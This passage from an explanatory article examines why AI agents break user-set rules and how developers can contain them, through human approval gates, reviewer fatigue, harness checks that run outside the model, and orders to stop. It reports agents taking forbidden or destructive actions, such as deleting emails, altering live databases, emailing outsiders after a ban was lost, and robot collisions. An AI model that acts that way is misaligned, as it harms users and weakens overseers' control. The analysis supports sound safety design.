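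**Requiring approval.** If OpenClaw had refused to delete any email until Yue pressed a button, losing her instruction would have done little damage. After the Replit incident, chief executive Amjad Masad announced a planning-only mode and automatic separation of development databases from live ones (Fortune, 2025). Replit also improved its rollback system, which limits the damage from violations but doesn't prevent them.

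Human approval makes an agent safer only if the reviewer catches forbidden actions. If an agent attempts a forbidden action at 0.1% of steps, the chance of at least one over 1,000 steps is 63%. A reviewer who independently stops 95% of these attempts reduces the chance that one gets through to about 5%. If the reviewer is tired of clicking "approve" and stops only half, it is 39%. Reviewer fatigue is a good reason to ask for approval only before actions that are hard to reverse.

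**Enforcing limits outside the model.** Xu and colleagues made the robot's agent submit each route to a separate program before moving. The program stores the obstacle's position outside the conversation and rejects any route that would bring the gripper too close to it, so the agent must plan another. A second component chooses a safe angle for picking up or releasing an object. With both in place, GPT-6 Astra's collision avoidance rate rose from 34.4% to 91.9%, and its task success rate from 50.0% to 81.2%.

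Some of that improvement came from the harness locating the objects and helping the agent plan around them, so some earlier collisions may have happened because the agent couldn't avoid them, not because it ignored the rule. Still, a check that runs before every movement works even when the model fails to recall or prioritize the rule, so it is the most dependable of the remedies for limits that a program can test.

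### What software cannot encode

After Yue's experience, several commenters argued that nobody should trust a prompt as a security guardrail. That is sound advice for deletions, payments and changes to live databases, where a program can recognise the action and block it. It is much less useful for an instruction such as "don't promise clients anything we can't deliver", because no simple program can tell which emails break it, and a harness that blocked every email would make the agent useless.

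Even the robot's checker tests only whether a route would hit the obstacle, not whether the arm might spill a cup or a person might want the arm to wait. Developers could add more checks, but each one covers a danger that somebody has already thought of. Instructions in ordinary language can cover situations that nobody listed, if the model applies them sensibly.

Prompts also leave less for the other safeguards to catch. In Chen's test, models broke the rules in 47% of runs when nobody had stated them and in none when the rules were visible. An agent that rarely attempts a forbidden action needs fewer interruptions, and its reviewer is more likely to pay attention to each one. Software should enforce the few limits that it can check and that would cause serious harm if broken, and prompts should handle the rest.

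### The danger in perfect obedience

Making compliance perfectly stable would remove the wording gap and the late failures, but the agent would then carry out harmful orders just as reliably, such as an order to wipe a rival's database. If an honest user named the wrong folder to delete, the agent would delete its contents without asking first.

Many of the violations in Chen's experiment happened because agents obeyed the user. For example, after compaction had removed a ban on emailing outsiders, an agent that sent such an email was doing what the user had asked. A model that followed the latest request more faithfully would have broken the lost rules more often.

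The models' willingness to refuse protected some users. Compaction raised violations by 50 points for rules specific to one company, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for widely shared safety norms. No model disclosed a customer's social security number or switched off audit logging, even after compaction had removed the rule against it. The models had presumably learned those refusals in training, so they didn't depend on the rule staying in the context.

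An agent that refuses harmful orders could also wrongly refuse an order to stop. Stopping usually does less harm than carrying on against the user's wishes, so developers have good reason to make orders to stop an exception to the agent's ability to refuse. They can also have the harness halt the run directly, whether or not the model complies.
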